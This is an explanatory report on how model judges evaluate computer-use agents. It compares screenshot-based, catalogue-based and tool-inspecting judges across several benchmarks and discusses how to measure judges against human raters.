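Wan and colleagues tested whether a judge gets worse at reading a detail when other images accompany it. From their 278 runs, they used the 123 whose outcome can be determined from a single screenshot. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, picked these runs and the decisive screenshot in each. The judge, CUAJudge running on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL-8B, always received the decisive screenshot. The researchers then added either more screenshots from the same run or images of random noise that took up the same number of tokens.

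Adding real screenshots lowered the judge's F1 from 68% to 61%. With noise images instead, F1 stayed level up to eight images and then rose. The input length was the same in both cases, so length alone can't explain the fall. The judge did worse because the added screenshots contained competing content, such as similar pages with slightly different details.

The extra screenshots also made the judge more likely to accept a run. Precision fell from 56% to 45%, while success recall rose slightly. In the Lucia's example, a judge that sees the restaurant, the right day and the right time on page after page may be more likely to overlook the missing confirmation on the last one.

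This is one small model, and another model chose the decisive screenshots. A larger model might cope better with the distraction.

Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDENT*, provide some evidence on a larger one. They built 220 tasks on English and Korean websites to test whether an agent's answer rests on things it actually saw. People wrote a list of facts that the agent needed to check for each task. The judge gives a run one of four labels:

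- The agent failed the task.
- The answer looks right, but the agent never saw the evidence it needed.
- The agent saw the evidence, but its answer includes claims that go beyond it.
- The agent saw the evidence, and it supports the answer.

The judge first writes a catalogue of the screenshots, copying the visible text from each one and listing visual details such as icons, badges, photographs and highlighted buttons. A second step matches catalogue entries to the required facts and to the claims in the agent's answer. A third step looks only at the cited entries and decides whether they support each fact and claim.

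In one run, the user wanted a data analytics certificate on Coursera that suited a beginner. The agent stayed on the home page, waited twice, then recommended a Google certificate and described its curriculum in detail. The catalogue contained a card with the certificate's name and provider, but nothing about its curriculum or whether beginners could take it. The recommendation was sensible, but the agent had checked almost none of it. The judge's second step still counted the title as proof that the course covered data analytics, and Nam and colleagues corrected this by hand.

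To test the catalogue, they compared it with three ways of giving the judge the screenshots directly. They kept the judge model, Qwen3-VL-235B, and the 126 test runs the same. The table shows how often the judge chose the same label as human annotators:

| What the judge got | Runs of 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written catalogue | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots at once, at reduced resolution | 72% | 64% | 68% |
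| Groups of eight screenshots, plus text extracted earlier | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Groups of eight screenshots | 63% | 58% | 58% |

The catalogue was ahead by at least 17 points at every length. The same model did the reading and the judging, so it could evidently make out many of the details when it only had to read the screenshots, but it made many more mistakes when it had to read and judge at the same time. Shrinking all the screenshots to fit them in at once loses small text, while splitting them into groups makes it harder to connect an early page with a late one.

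When the first step writes a catalogue, the later steps can't use anything it leaves out. In one run, an agent recommended a table from the furniture site Chairish and described its round top and slim legs. The product photo showed both, but the catalogue didn't mention them, so three judge models failed to recognise the answer as fully supported. Judges agreed with people less often on tasks that depended on images than on tasks that depended on wording (85.7% versus 95.2% for Qwen3-VL-235B).

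SeekJudge also relies on written notes, but its Seek agent can go back and ask about a screenshot. That helps only if something in the timeline leads the agent to ask a useful question.

### Text against animations

In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) had two agents attempt the same task and asked people which did better. For 25 of these comparisons, they gave GPT-4o the agents' text output, including the goal and actions at each step, along with animations of what happened in the browser. GPT-4o could choose either agent or a tie.

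GPT-4o's judgment matched that of the person who had submitted the task 68% of the time. Agreement rose to 79% when the model was given only the text, and fell to 48% when it was given only the animations, although its reported confidence rose in the latter case.

The gain from dropping the animations is only two or three comparisons, which could easily be chance. The human verdicts were also inconsistent. When new people judged the same comparisons, their majority matched the original choice only 63.2% of the time, and most of the disagreement was about when to call a tie. The fall to 48% is larger and fits Sun and colleagues' finding that judges get a lot from the text.

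### How the results fit together

These experiments seem to conflict, but they tested different things. Sun and colleagues found that the number of screenshots barely matters, while Wan and colleagues found that extra screenshots do harm. Nam and colleagues found a large gain from turning screenshots into text, and Anupam and colleagues found that a judge did slightly better with no images.

Only Sun and colleagues varied the number of screenshots on a broad set of runs. In such a set, an extra screenshot can supply a missing fact or distract the judge from one it already has, and accuracy stays flat if the two effects are about the same size. In Wan and colleagues' test, the extra screenshots could only distract, because the judge already had the one it needed to judge the run. The two results can therefore both be true, although neither study tested whether the two effects cancel out. Sun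 and colleagues' judges also had the full text of the run, which would make up for many missing screenshots.

Wan and colleagues and Nam and colleagues both found that a model reads screenshots better a few at a time than all together. Nam and colleagues' judge was a large model, so the problem isn't confined to small ones.

The size of the gain probably depends on what the judge is asked, though. Nam and colleagues' labels require the judge to know whether particular facts appeared on the screen, which the agent's own text can't show. With the catalogue, their judges and the human annotators disagreed mostly about the evidence and rarely about whether the task had succeeded. A developer who needs only a yes or no on success may therefore gain much less than 17 points.

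Sun et al. and Anupam et al. removed text from the judge's input and found that the agent's record of its own run helps the judge a lot, with most of the benefit coming from the actions. But the text can't replace a careful reading of the screen. On the hard part of OSReward, judges were worst at catching failures in which the agent had misread the screen, and better at catching bad plans, which show up in the text.

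For a success verdict on a short run, the last five screenshots and the full action list are a reasonable, inexpensive choice. The judge should also see the agent's closing answer if the user asked for information. If it matters whether the agent saw what it claims, or if one small detail can make a run fail, it is worth paying for a model to read the screenshots separately.

Choosing what to show the judge is hardest for long runs. Sun and colleagues also tried eight judges on OSWorld, a desktop benchmark with its own programmatic checkers. On runs of more than 16 steps, the judges' accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and their false positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. Sun and colleagues think this happened because the last five screenshots can't confirm that an agent completed a long task. They may be right, but long tasks are also harder to judge for other reasons, such as having more requirements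 to check. Nam and colleagues' comparison comes closer to a direct test. Their catalogue kept its lead on runs of 35 to 50 steps, but the comparison didn't include a judge that saw only the last few screenshots.

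## Checking results that no screenshot shows

Choosing better screenshots helps a judge only if one of them shows the result. Suppose a user has a presentation open in LibreOffice Impress, a free program much like PowerPoint, and asks an agent to export it to the desktop as an image called res.png. The agent opens the export dialog, types the name and clicks the button. The dialog closes, and the Impress window looks just as it did before, so it doesn't show whether res.png is on the desktop or whether it is the right image.

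Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Interactive Reward Agent* to argue that a judge should be able to inspect the computer itself. How much that can help depends on how much the screenshots leave out.

### What a screenshot leaves out

Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, test whether models understand how a desktop changes between screenshots. They divide the state of a desktop at time $t$ into five parts:

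$$s_t = (v_t, h_t, p_t, r_t, c_t)$$

The last column of this table applies their division to the export task.

| Part | What it covers | In the export task |
|---|---|---|
| $v_t$, visible interface | What the screen displays | The slide in the Impress window |
| $h_t$, hidden application state | Keyboard focus, selection, clipboard, unsaved changes | Whether the presentation has unsaved changes |
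| $p_t$, saved files | Documents, attachments and other stored files | Whether res.png exists, and what it contains |
| $r_t$, running processes | Which programs are running or frozen | Whether Impress froze during the export |
| $c_t$, task context | Corrections and safety limits | A later message asking for a different file name |

A screenshot is only a rendering of this state, which Pillai and colleagues write as $o_t = R(s_t)$. The function $R$ discards most of the state, so two different states can produce nearly the same screenshot. For example, a saved document and an unsaved one may differ on screen by a single character in the title bar. Screenshots can also differ when nothing that matters to the task has changed, as when a cursor blinks.

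### The limit on judging from a record

Suppose a judge receives identical records of 100 runs, with the same screenshots and the same closing message. In 70 of the runs the agent saved the file, and in the other 30 it didn't. The judge has no reason to treat any one of these runs differently from the rest. If it accepts them all, it is right 70 times, and if it rejects them all, it is right 30 times. If it accepts each run at random with probability $q$, its expected accuracy is

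$$0.7q + 0.3(1 - q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

which is never more than 70%. A more capable model would do no better, and neither would a human expert, because the missing fact isn't in the record. The judge that reaches 70% does so by accepting all 30 failures, so its false positive rate on these runs is 100%.

The same reasoning gives a limit for a whole benchmark. Sort the runs into groups whose records the judge has no way of telling apart. (The records may differ in details such as the clock, as long as those details reveal nothing about success.) If group $g$ contains a share $w_g$ of all runs, and a share $p_g$ of the runs in it succeeded, the highest possible accuracy is

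$$A_{\max} = \sum_g w_g \max(p_g,\, 1 - p_g)$$

If the records are enough to judge three-quarters of the runs, and the other quarter are like the 100 runs above, the limit is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 92.5%.

Giving the judge more evidence can raise the limit on its accuracy. Suppose the judge of the 100 runs also gets the action log, which shows whether the agent pressed the save shortcut. The agent pressed it in 65 of the 70 runs that saved the file and in 5 of the 30 that didn't. In those 5, the save failed without a message. The judge can now accept the 70 runs with the shortcut, 65 of which succeeded, and reject the 30 without it, 25 of which failed. Its accuracy rises to 90%. It would have to check the disk to judge the other 10 correctly.

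### Errors that a better reader would avoid

Many of a judge's mistakes come from missing or misreading evidence that is in the record. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes some typical examples. Its benchmark has 181 tasks in 17 Windows programs, and most of the tasks involve more than one program. Each feasible task has an average of about five intermediate checkpoints, such as "the resized photo is saved as logo_cropped.png". A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, decides whether the agent reached each checkpoint and whether the final result is correct.

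To test this judge, two people independently graded the runs of 100 tasks, covering 518 checkpoints. The judge's kappa with their consensus was 0.87 on checkpoints and 0.83 on final results. Li and colleagues put the disagreements down mainly to what was visible, not to faulty logic:

- The judge wrongly accepted a checkpoint when the actions looked successful but another window covered the place where the result should have appeared.
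- The judge wrongly rejected a checkpoint when the required state appeared briefly and then vanished, for instance because the agent minimised the window or switched to another.

A judge that checked earlier screenshots could avoid the wrong rejections, since one of them may show the state. It could also avoid some of the wrong acceptances by detecting the covering window and looking for a screenshot without it. If no screenshot shows the state, it is hidden, and the judge can only guess it from the actions.

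The high kappa values don't show that the judge handles hidden state well, because the two annotators also worked from the recorded runs. If an agent appeared to save a file but the file never reached the disk, the annotators and the judge could all accept the run, and the test would count this as agreement. The 70% limit applies to agreement with the truth, and a judge can agree with human readers far more often than that if both make the same wrong guesses. Measuring errors about hidden state requires labels from a source that can read that state.

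### A judge and scripts on the same 120 tasks

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a judge with programmatic checkers. It has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs. A model writes the checkers, which read each program's state through whatever channel is most reliable, such as a saved file, a settings database or a browser's debugging interface.

Human annotators, a model judge and the checkers each evaluated the completed runs for 120 tasks. The judge and the checkers used the same list of criteria. The judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps that mattered for each criterion. It then scored the criterion from the screenshots of those steps, and could request more screenshots.

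| | Criteria on which it agreed with people | Tasks on which it agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic checkers | 97.3% | 113 of 120 (94%) |
| Model judge | 92.2% | 95 of 120 (79%) |

A five-point gap on single criteria became a 15-point gap on whole tasks. The benchmark's tasks have about seven checks on average, and one wrong answer can change the verdict on a task.

Wei and colleagues give two explanations for the judge's errors. First, important mistakes can be tiny on the screen. In their example, the agent was supposed to type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent spreadsheet cells but typed both words into one. The sheet looks about right in a screenshot, especially a shrunken one with thin grid lines, but a checker that reads the file finds the second cell empty. Second, in tasks involving a terminal, a window for typed commands, the evidence is often out of view. A screenshot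 shows only one part of the terminal at one moment, so it may not show an error message that has scrolled off the screen or reveal that a required file is missing.

A better judge could catch the spreadsheet mistake if the image were clear enough, but the missing file may not be visible in any screenshot. The comparison doesn't show how many of the judge's 25 disagreements had each cause. Wei and colleagues sent the annotators the completed runs, so the annotators probably worked from much the same record as the judge. If so, most of the 25 would be misreadings.

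The comparison also favours the checkers in one respect. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 generated tasks from the benchmark because each had at least one criterion that the checkers couldn't fully verify. Some results, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes, are easier to judge by eye.

Checkers that read hidden state can also misread it. In one run, an agent correctly tagged and rated three photographs in the photo program darktable, but the checker marked four of the ten criteria as failed because it looked for the tags in a database file where darktable no longer keeps them. A model judge got all ten criteria right. Wei and colleagues use such disagreements to find faulty checkers. They ran 450 simple tasks for this purpose and traced 76 disagreements to the checkers. An automatic repair procedure fixed 68 of these. Before the repairs, the checkers agreed with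 people on about 85% of the 120 tasks, only six points more than the judge did.

### A judge that inspects the computer

The Interactive Reward Agent is a vision-language model that examines the computer with tools after the computer-use agent has stopped, deciding for itself what to check. It is meant to combine a checker's access to hidden state with a model judge's ability to handle new tasks. Shi and colleagues built it partly to supply training rewards, which a later section covers.

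It receives the instruction, the first and last screenshots and access to the machine. It then works in three stages:

1. It writes a list of completion conditions, each a concrete fact that should hold at the end.
2. It checks the conditions one by one. For each, it reasons about what evidence it needs, uses a tool, reads the result, and either decides or tries another tool. It marks a condition as met only if it finds explicit evidence.
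3. It averages the results. If $y_i$ is 1 for a condition that is met and 0 otherwise, the score for $N$ conditions is

$$r = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

A run counts as a success if the score is above 0.8. A run can pass with one condition unmet only if there are at least six conditions, since four out of five gives exactly 0.8.

The tools fall into three groups. System tools run commands, list folders, and read files and the accessibility tree, a structured description of the buttons, fields and text in a window. Application tools open particular formats, such as a spreadsheet or a presentation. Interface tools click, type and scroll as a person would, and the judge is instructed to use them last.

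For the export task, the judge might write these conditions:

| Condition | How the judge could check it |
|---|---|
| The desktop folder contains a file called res.png | List the folder |
| The file is a valid PNG image | Run a command that reports the file's type |
| The image shows the requested slide | Open it and compare it with the presentation |

If the agent cancelled the dialog, there is no file, and the score is 0. If it exported the wrong slide, the score is 2/3, which is also a failure. A judge given only the first and last screenshots would probably see the same Impress window in both cases.

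Some conditions take more searching to check. In one run, a user complained that Chrome always opened on funbrain.com. The first and last screenshots showed the same settings page. The judge first looked for Chrome's settings in a folder that didn't exist, then found the right one and saw no mention of funbrain.com. It also checked Chrome's policy files and the desktop shortcut, either of which could have opened the site, and accepted the run. The same model without tools had scored the run 0.10 out of 1.

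### Results on GUI-RewardBench

To test the judge, Shi and colleagues built GUI-RewardBench, a set of runs on Ubuntu, a Linux desktop system. They had two agents attempt tasks in 10 categories of application, replayed the recorded actions on several virtual machines, and kept the 321 of 327 runs that ended in much the same state each time. In 192 of these runs, the result is a file that the judge has to open, and in 89 it depends on hidden settings. A judge can typically see the result on the screen in only the other 40. After the judge finishes, a checking program written for the task examines the same machine and supplies the correct answer.

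The other judges came from four earlier systems for training agents, and none of them could use tools. The error rates in this table are calculated from Shi and colleagues' counts.

| Judge | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebRL's | 47.0% | 0% | 99% |
| ZeroGUI's | 67.6% | 19% | 44% |
| DigiRL's | 78.5% | 5% | 36% |
| DistRL's | 78.8% | 6% | 35% |
| Interactive Reward Agent, Qwen3.6 | 85.0% | 10% | 20% |
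| Interactive Reward Agent, GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 5% | 24% |
| Interactive Reward Agent, GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 5% | 22% |

WebRL's judge, designed for websites, accepted only one run. The false positive rate was already low with DigiRL's and DistRL's judges, and inspection helped almost entirely by accepting more of the real successes. In one of these, the agent had completed a spreadsheet task with a typed command, but the spreadsheet window hadn't refreshed. A judge looking at the last screenshot saw the old values and rejected the run. The Interactive Reward Agent opened the file and found the new values.

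The high false negative rates are the opposite of what a leniency bias would produce. The passing mark of 0.8 may explain part of this. In two of the published examples, the model without tools gave a successful run 0.75, apparently because the result looked right but the model couldn't confirm it. A lower mark would have passed both runs, but it would probably also have passed more failed runs.

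Comparing the same model with and without inspection is fairer than comparing different systems. GPT-5.5 scored 78.5% from the first and last screenshots alone and 86.9% with inspection. With inspection, GPT-5.4 gained 9.1 points and Qwen3.6 gained 6.2. The gains over the four earlier judges were clearest for the media player VLC, the email program Thunderbird, and tasks that span several programs, where the evidence is often in files or settings.

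However, the judge without tools never saw the list of actions, and Sun and colleagues found that including it raises accuracy by several points. A judge with the full action log and more screenshots might have closed some of the gap, but Shi and colleagues didn't test one.

A judge also has to know what to do with its tools. Shi and colleagues tested a judge that could only click and type in the interface and had no list of conditions to verify. This setup helped GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but it made Qwen3.6 reject many more successful runs. They suggest that Qwen3.6 took its own failure to find evidence as a sign that the agent had failed. With the conditions and the full set of tools, Qwen3.6 rejected fewer successful runs than either GPT model.

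Shi and colleagues also compared the GPT-5.5 version with human reviewers on 100 new model-generated tasks. The judge accepted 23 runs, all of which the reviewers also accepted. It rejected 77, including 6 that the reviewers considered successful. Five of those six were among the 35 LibreOffice tasks, where kappa was 0.62, compared with 0.84 overall.

### When the judge checks the wrong thing

Shi and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the conditions that the judge wrote. In these four cases, the judge found the relevant facts but disagreed with the checker about what the user wanted:

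| Request | What the judge found | Judge's verdict | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror my figure horizontally | A flip in the image editor's undo history, with the save dialog still open | Success | Failure |
| Have Chrome warn me about unsafe websites | Standard protection switched on | Success | Failure, because it required enhanced protection |
| Set the terminal's background to the Solarized Dark theme | A dark theme, but not Solarized Dark | Failure | Success |
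| Bold the text on slide 1, and enlarge and underline the title | Correct title, but another text box not in bold | Failure | Success |

Shi and colleagues count all four as errors by the judge. That is fair for the first, since most people who ask for an edited image expect to find it saved. The last two are less clearly errors, because the judge interpreted the request literally and the checker accepted something looser. So some of the 13% of verdicts counted as errors may reflect a different standard of success.

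Benchmarks can differ on whether an agent has to save its work. In programs where saving matters, OpenComputer's software tries to save the open file before the checkers run, so an agent that didn't save could pass there and fail on GUI-RewardBench.

The judge also doesn't always use its tools. In one run, the agent made VLC fill the screen, as the user wanted. The last screenshot showed playback controls over the video, which the judge took as proof that VLC was still in a window. It could have queried the system for the window's size but didn't.

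Its instructions forbid any condition that the task doesn't strictly require. This guards against phantom criteria but leaves side effects unchecked. If an agent exported res.png correctly and also deleted another file, the judge would have no reason to look for the missing file.

### Other judges with and without tools

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether tools help judges more generally. Its 516 runs cover web research, file and database work, and office programs, with the 104 office runs taken from OSWorld. Programmatic checkers supplied the first labels, and people then inspected each run to correct them. For these runs, the team replayed the agent's actions on a separate cloud machine and let the judge examine the result.

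They tested two models with and without tools, and a larger group only without tools. The table gives F1, which combines precision with success recall, for the two models and for Gemini 3 Pro, the best overall of those tested without tools.

| Judge model | Tools | PowerPoint | Word | Excel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | No | 45% | 48% | 64% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 76% | 72% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 58% | 70% | 70% |
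| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 83% | 79% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 76% | 72% | 74% |

Across all subjects, tools raised F1 by about 13 points for both models. A judge that accepts every run scores an F1 of 67% on a set where half the runs succeeded. If about half the office runs succeeded, GPT-5-mini without tools scored lower than that, most likely because it rejected many successful runs.

Gemini 3 Pro without tools matched GPT-5-mini with tools on PowerPoint and Word. A strong model can evidently work out much about the final document from the record of the run, so tools help a weak judge partly by making its reading task easier. The test sets are small (only 24 runs for Word), so differences of a few points mean little.

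Giving the judge more turns with its tools raised F1, with most of the gain coming in the first few turns. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5-mini did better with medium reasoning than with low, but slightly worse with high than with medium.

### What inspection costs and where it stops

Inspection takes more computation. On GUI-RewardBench, GPT-5.5 used about 3,000 tokens per run to judge from two screenshots. With inspection, the median was about 15,000 and the mean about 60,000, because a few runs took far more than the rest. Qwen3.6 had a mean of about 139,000. It used its tools about seven times per run, and half of those were clicks and other interface actions. GPT-5.5 used its tools between two and three times per run, mostly for typed commands that read a file or setting directly.

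Like a script, a judge that inspects the computer needs it to be in the state the agent left it in. If the machine is gone, someone has to rebuild its final state by replaying the agent's actions, which works only if they lead to the same result each time. Shi and colleagues and AJ-Bench both dropped tasks that ended differently across replays, and AJ-Bench mentions pop-up windows as one cause. Their results therefore apply to tasks that behave predictably. On a live website, a replay could also do damage. For example, replaying the booking at Lucia's might reserve a second table.

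A judge can change the computer it inspects. On GUI-RewardBench, the checkers found 171 successful runs after each of the four judges without tools, but only 152 to 164 after the Interactive Reward Agent, although the replayed actions were the same. Shi and colleagues say that judges may alter what they inspect, though they also mention delays, network problems and imperfect replays as sources of variation. In one run, the user wanted a VLC setting to survive a restart, so the judge tried to close the player to test it. Its clicks missed the close button, and it found the setting in a file instead. If the clicks had landed, VLC would have been closed when the checker ran. Reading files is safer than clicking, and a judge working on a copy of the virtual machine couldn't change the original.

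Tools for reading the agent's computer can't read records on other people's servers, such as the booking at Lucia's. The judge could look for a confirmation email in the user's inbox, or sign in to the site as the user and open the list of reservations. Either would be good evidence, but both require access to the user's accounts, and some sites provide neither an email nor a list. The agent is often better placed to collect this evidence before it stops, and a later section covers agents that do so.

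## Measuring the judge against human raters

When neither programmatic checkers nor tools can access the records that show whether a run succeeded, as on most live websites, developers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people who have read the same runs. These tests can give very different results for the same judge. WebVoyager's evaluator reached a kappa of 0.70 with human raters in 2024, but in 2026 its kappa was 0.31 on one set of runs and 0.13 on another.

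### How to run the comparison

A sound test has six steps:

1. Collect runs from several agents, on tasks like those the judge will face in use. A judge that catches one agent's mistakes may miss another's.
2. Give the raters the written standard for success and some practice runs. Rosset and colleagues started their outside raters on ten runs with known answers.
3. Have at least two people label each run independently, without seeing the judge's verdict.
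4. Record how often the raters agree before anyone settles a dispute.
5. Settle the disputes. Xue and colleagues used a third rater, Lù and colleagues had the raters talk it through, and Sun and colleagues had two senior reviewers decide together.
6. Compare the judge with the settled labels, report both of its error rates, and set the result beside the raters' agreement with each other.

The raters' agreement is a guide to how well a judge could do. If two careful people reach the same verdict on only 80% of runs, a judge can't be expected to match both of them on 95%. But the comparison is easy to get wrong. Suppose two readers are wrong on shares $a$ and $b$ of the runs, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their expected agreement is

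$$(1-a)(1-b) + ab$$

If two human raters each mislabel 10% of runs as pass or fail, and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of runs. A judge with the same independent error rate also agrees with each rater on 82% of runs, but it matches error-free labels on 90%. Comparing the judge's 90% with the raters' 82% makes the judge look more accurate than a person when they are equally accurate.

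### The tests of 2024 and 2025

He et al. tested WebVoyager's evaluator against human labels on 300 tasks. Rosset et al. report that it agreed with people on 85.3% of the tasks, with a kappa of 0.70, which matched the raters' agreement with each other.

In a larger test of WebJudge, Xue and colleagues had six agents attempt the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web, and at least two people labelled every run. Using OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, WebJudge matched the labels on 85.7% of runs on average. WebVoyager's evaluator matched them on 78.7% with the same model and 73.9% with GPT-4o.

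The WebJudge paper reports no kappa, but it can be calculated from the success and agreement rates. For OpenAI's agent Operator, the human raters passed 61.3% of runs, WebJudge passed 58.3%, and the two agreed on 83.7%. Chance would give about 52% agreement, so kappa is about 0.66. Across the six agents, kappa ranges from 0.65 to 0.74.

Lù and colleagues' results on AgentRewardBench look much worse. The benchmark has 1,302 runs by agents built on four models, covering 351 tasks from five older benchmarks. Six experts on web agents labelled the runs and could inspect the website itself when the screenshots were not enough. None of the 12 judges had a precision above 70%, so even the best judge was wrong about roughly three in ten of the runs it accepted. Lù and colleagues concluded that model judges were not yet reliable enough to evaluate or train agents.

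The best judge there used GPT-4o and read a text description of the final page. Its precision was 69.8%, and it accepted 83.1% of the successful runs. About 27% of the benchmark's runs succeeded, so in 1,000 typical runs the judge would correctly accept about 227 of 273 successes and wrongly accept about 98 of 727 failures. Its false positive rate would be roughly 13%, its accuracy 86% and its kappa 0.66, about as good as WebJudge's results on Online-Mind2Web. Its precision was low largely because so few runs succeeded.

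WebJudge later reached a precision of 82.0% on the same benchmark, but it did so by rejecting more runs. The experts passed 55.1% of the WebArena runs by the agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and WebJudge passed only 33.3%.

### CUAVerifierBench

Rosset and colleagues tested their Universal Verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 runs. In-house experts labelled 140 runs on tasks from WebTailBench, and outside raters hired through the company Browserbase labelled the other 106, on tasks from Online-Mind2Web. The table compares the verdicts of three judges with the human labels on whether the user got what they wanted.

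| Judge | In-house labels: kappa | False positive rate | Outside labels: kappa | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's evaluator (GPT-4o) | 0.31 | 45% | 0.13 | 60% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 0.44 | 22% | 0.26 | 40% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 0.64 | 1% | 0.58 | 8% |

The Universal Verifier has a newer base model, but giving the other two GPT-5.2 as well closed only part of the gap.

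All 246 runs come from Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft, so the test doesn't show how the judge would handle another agent's mistakes. The team also tuned the judge on the in-house runs, through 32 versions over three weeks. The outside labels are the fairer test in that respect, and the judge's false positive rate was higher on them.

The numbers of failed runs are also small, and the published rates imply 59 in the in-house set. A judge that wrongly accepts none of $n$ failed runs could still have an actual false positive rate of up to about $3/n$, which is 5% here. Kappa also varies by chance, and the Universal Verifier's kappa on the in-house set ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 when the judge was rerun with identical prompts.

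Rosset and colleagues conclude that their judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The two outside raters' kappa with each other was between 0.53 and 0.57, and the judge's kappa with their combined labels was 0.58. But the combined labels are probably more accurate than either rater's own labels, which favours the judge. The raters had also read the judge's verdict and reasoning before they gave the labels used for the 0.58.

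### Did the judge correct the raters or sway them?

The outside raters labelled each run twice. The first time, they saw the instruction, the agent's run and the judge's list of criteria without any scores. They then saw the judge's verdict and scores and said whether they agreed. Kappa between the judge and the raters' combined label rose from 0.39 to 0.63. (The 0.58 is an average over three runs of the judge.)

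| | Before seeing the judge's verdict | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the judge | 79% | 91% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Successful runs that the judge rejected | 62% | 35% |
| Failed runs that the judge accepted | 5% | 4% |

The raters changed 34 individual verdicts, about one in six. They changed 31 from pass to fail and two from fail to pass, in each case agreeing with the judge. Only one change moved away from the judge's verdict.

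This could be deference, since people often go along with a confident written explanation. But one rater's account of the changes suggests that the judge had found real mistakes:

- The user wanted the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the filters correctly but chose the wrong car, and a cheaper one was visible in the results.
- The user wanted a list of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps. The agent found the right page but never gave the user the list.
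- The agent listed the services at some UPS locations. They sounded plausible, but none of them appeared in any screenshot.

Anyone can check the first two in the record. The third depends partly on a strict rule about evidence that the judge applied and the rater did not.

The published rates imply that the judge rejected about 18 runs that the raters together had passed. After reading its reasons, the raters accepted about 12 of those rejections and kept their own verdict on about 6. They hardly changed their verdicts on the few runs that they had failed and the judge had accepted.

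Most of the changes were probably corrections, since a rater can easily miss one wrong detail in a long run but confirm it once someone points it out. However, the revised labels still favour this judge, because they fix only the mistakes it flagged and keep any it shared with the raters. The same labels were also the reference for WebJudge and WebVoyager's evaluator, whose reasoning the raters never saw.

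The labels the raters gave before seeing the judge's verdict are the right ones for comparing the judge with a second person. On those labels, the judge did worse than the raters, with a kappa of 0.39 against their 0.57. The judge's 79% accuracy isn't directly comparable to the 79.6% of runs on which the raters agreed with each other, because by the formula above, raters who agree that often are each right about 88% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated. Having new raters settle the disputed runs would give a better answer than either set of labels, if they saw arguments for both verdicts and didn't know which verdict was the judge's.

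### OSReward

OSReward is the broadest of these tests. Its 1,019 runs cover websites, Android phones, Windows and Ubuntu, and the agents use models from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families. Three computer-science graduate students rated each run and had to write down their reasons. Software had already removed runs spoiled by anti-bot blocks or crashes.

All three raters agreed on 75% of the runs, and any two of them agreed on 83.3%. Sun and colleagues report a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797. Alpha is similar to kappa but allows for more than two raters. The usual correction for chance reduces the 83.3% to only about 0.66, close to WebJudge's agreement with human raters.

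Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate of the 27 judges tested, at 89.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 89.5%. The weakest judge scored 69.4%. With about a thousand runs, each figure is uncertain by about two points, so the leaders are effectively tied. The newest judges came out in April and May 2026, so the ranking doesn't cover later models.

Sun and colleagues don't report how often a single rater matched the final label, but their counts give a range. The raters split on 282 runs. If all 109 dropped runs were among these, 173 disputed runs remain in the benchmark. In each two-to-one split, either one or two raters matched the final label, depending on which side the senior reviewers took. A typical rater would therefore have matched the final label on between 89% and 94% of runs. The best judge is at the lower end of that range, but the comparison favours the raters, because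 their verdict became the label whenever all three agreed.

On the hard part of the benchmark, which is mostly runs that the raters disagreed on, every judge's accuracy fell by 20 to 43 points. The judges averaged 52%, and the best scored 69.7%. Judges fail on runs that also divide people, but these results aren't evidence that they do much worse than one person reading the run once, because the same reasoning suggests that a single rater would have scored between 60% and 80%.

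### Why one judge scores well in one test and badly in another

How often a judge agrees with people can depend a great deal on the agent being judged. Xue and colleagues changed only the agent, keeping the tasks and the labelling procedure the same. The table shows how often each judge, using o4-mini, agreed with people. Pan and colleagues introduced the final-screenshot judge.

| Agent | Runs that people passed | Final-screenshot judge | WebVoyager's evaluator | WebJudge |
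|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 28% | 85.7% | 80.3% | 86.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29% | 84.3% | 81.7% | 87.0% |
| Browser Use | 30% | 86.0% | 79.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56% | 68.0% | 74.3% | 82.3% |
| Operator | 61% | 73.3% | 78.3% | 83.7% |

The final-screenshot judge beat WebVoyager's evaluator on the three weaker agents and lost to it on the two stronger ones, so a ranking of judges based on one agent can be wrong for another. Xue and colleagues attribute the reversal to run length. Operator's runs often exceed 100 screenshots, and the last screenshot leaves out most of what happened.

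The mix of successes and failures also affects kappa, but it explains only a small part of the difference between two tests of WebJudge on Online-Mind2Web tasks. WebJudge's kappa was at least 0.65 in Xue and colleagues' test and 0.26 in CUAVerifierBench. In the first test, it wrongly accepted about 9% of failures and wrongly rejected about 24% of successes, on average. With those error rates and the second test's low share of successes (about 17%), its kappa would be about 0.61. The rest of the drop came from WebJudge making more mistakes in the second test, including wrongly accepting 40% of failures.

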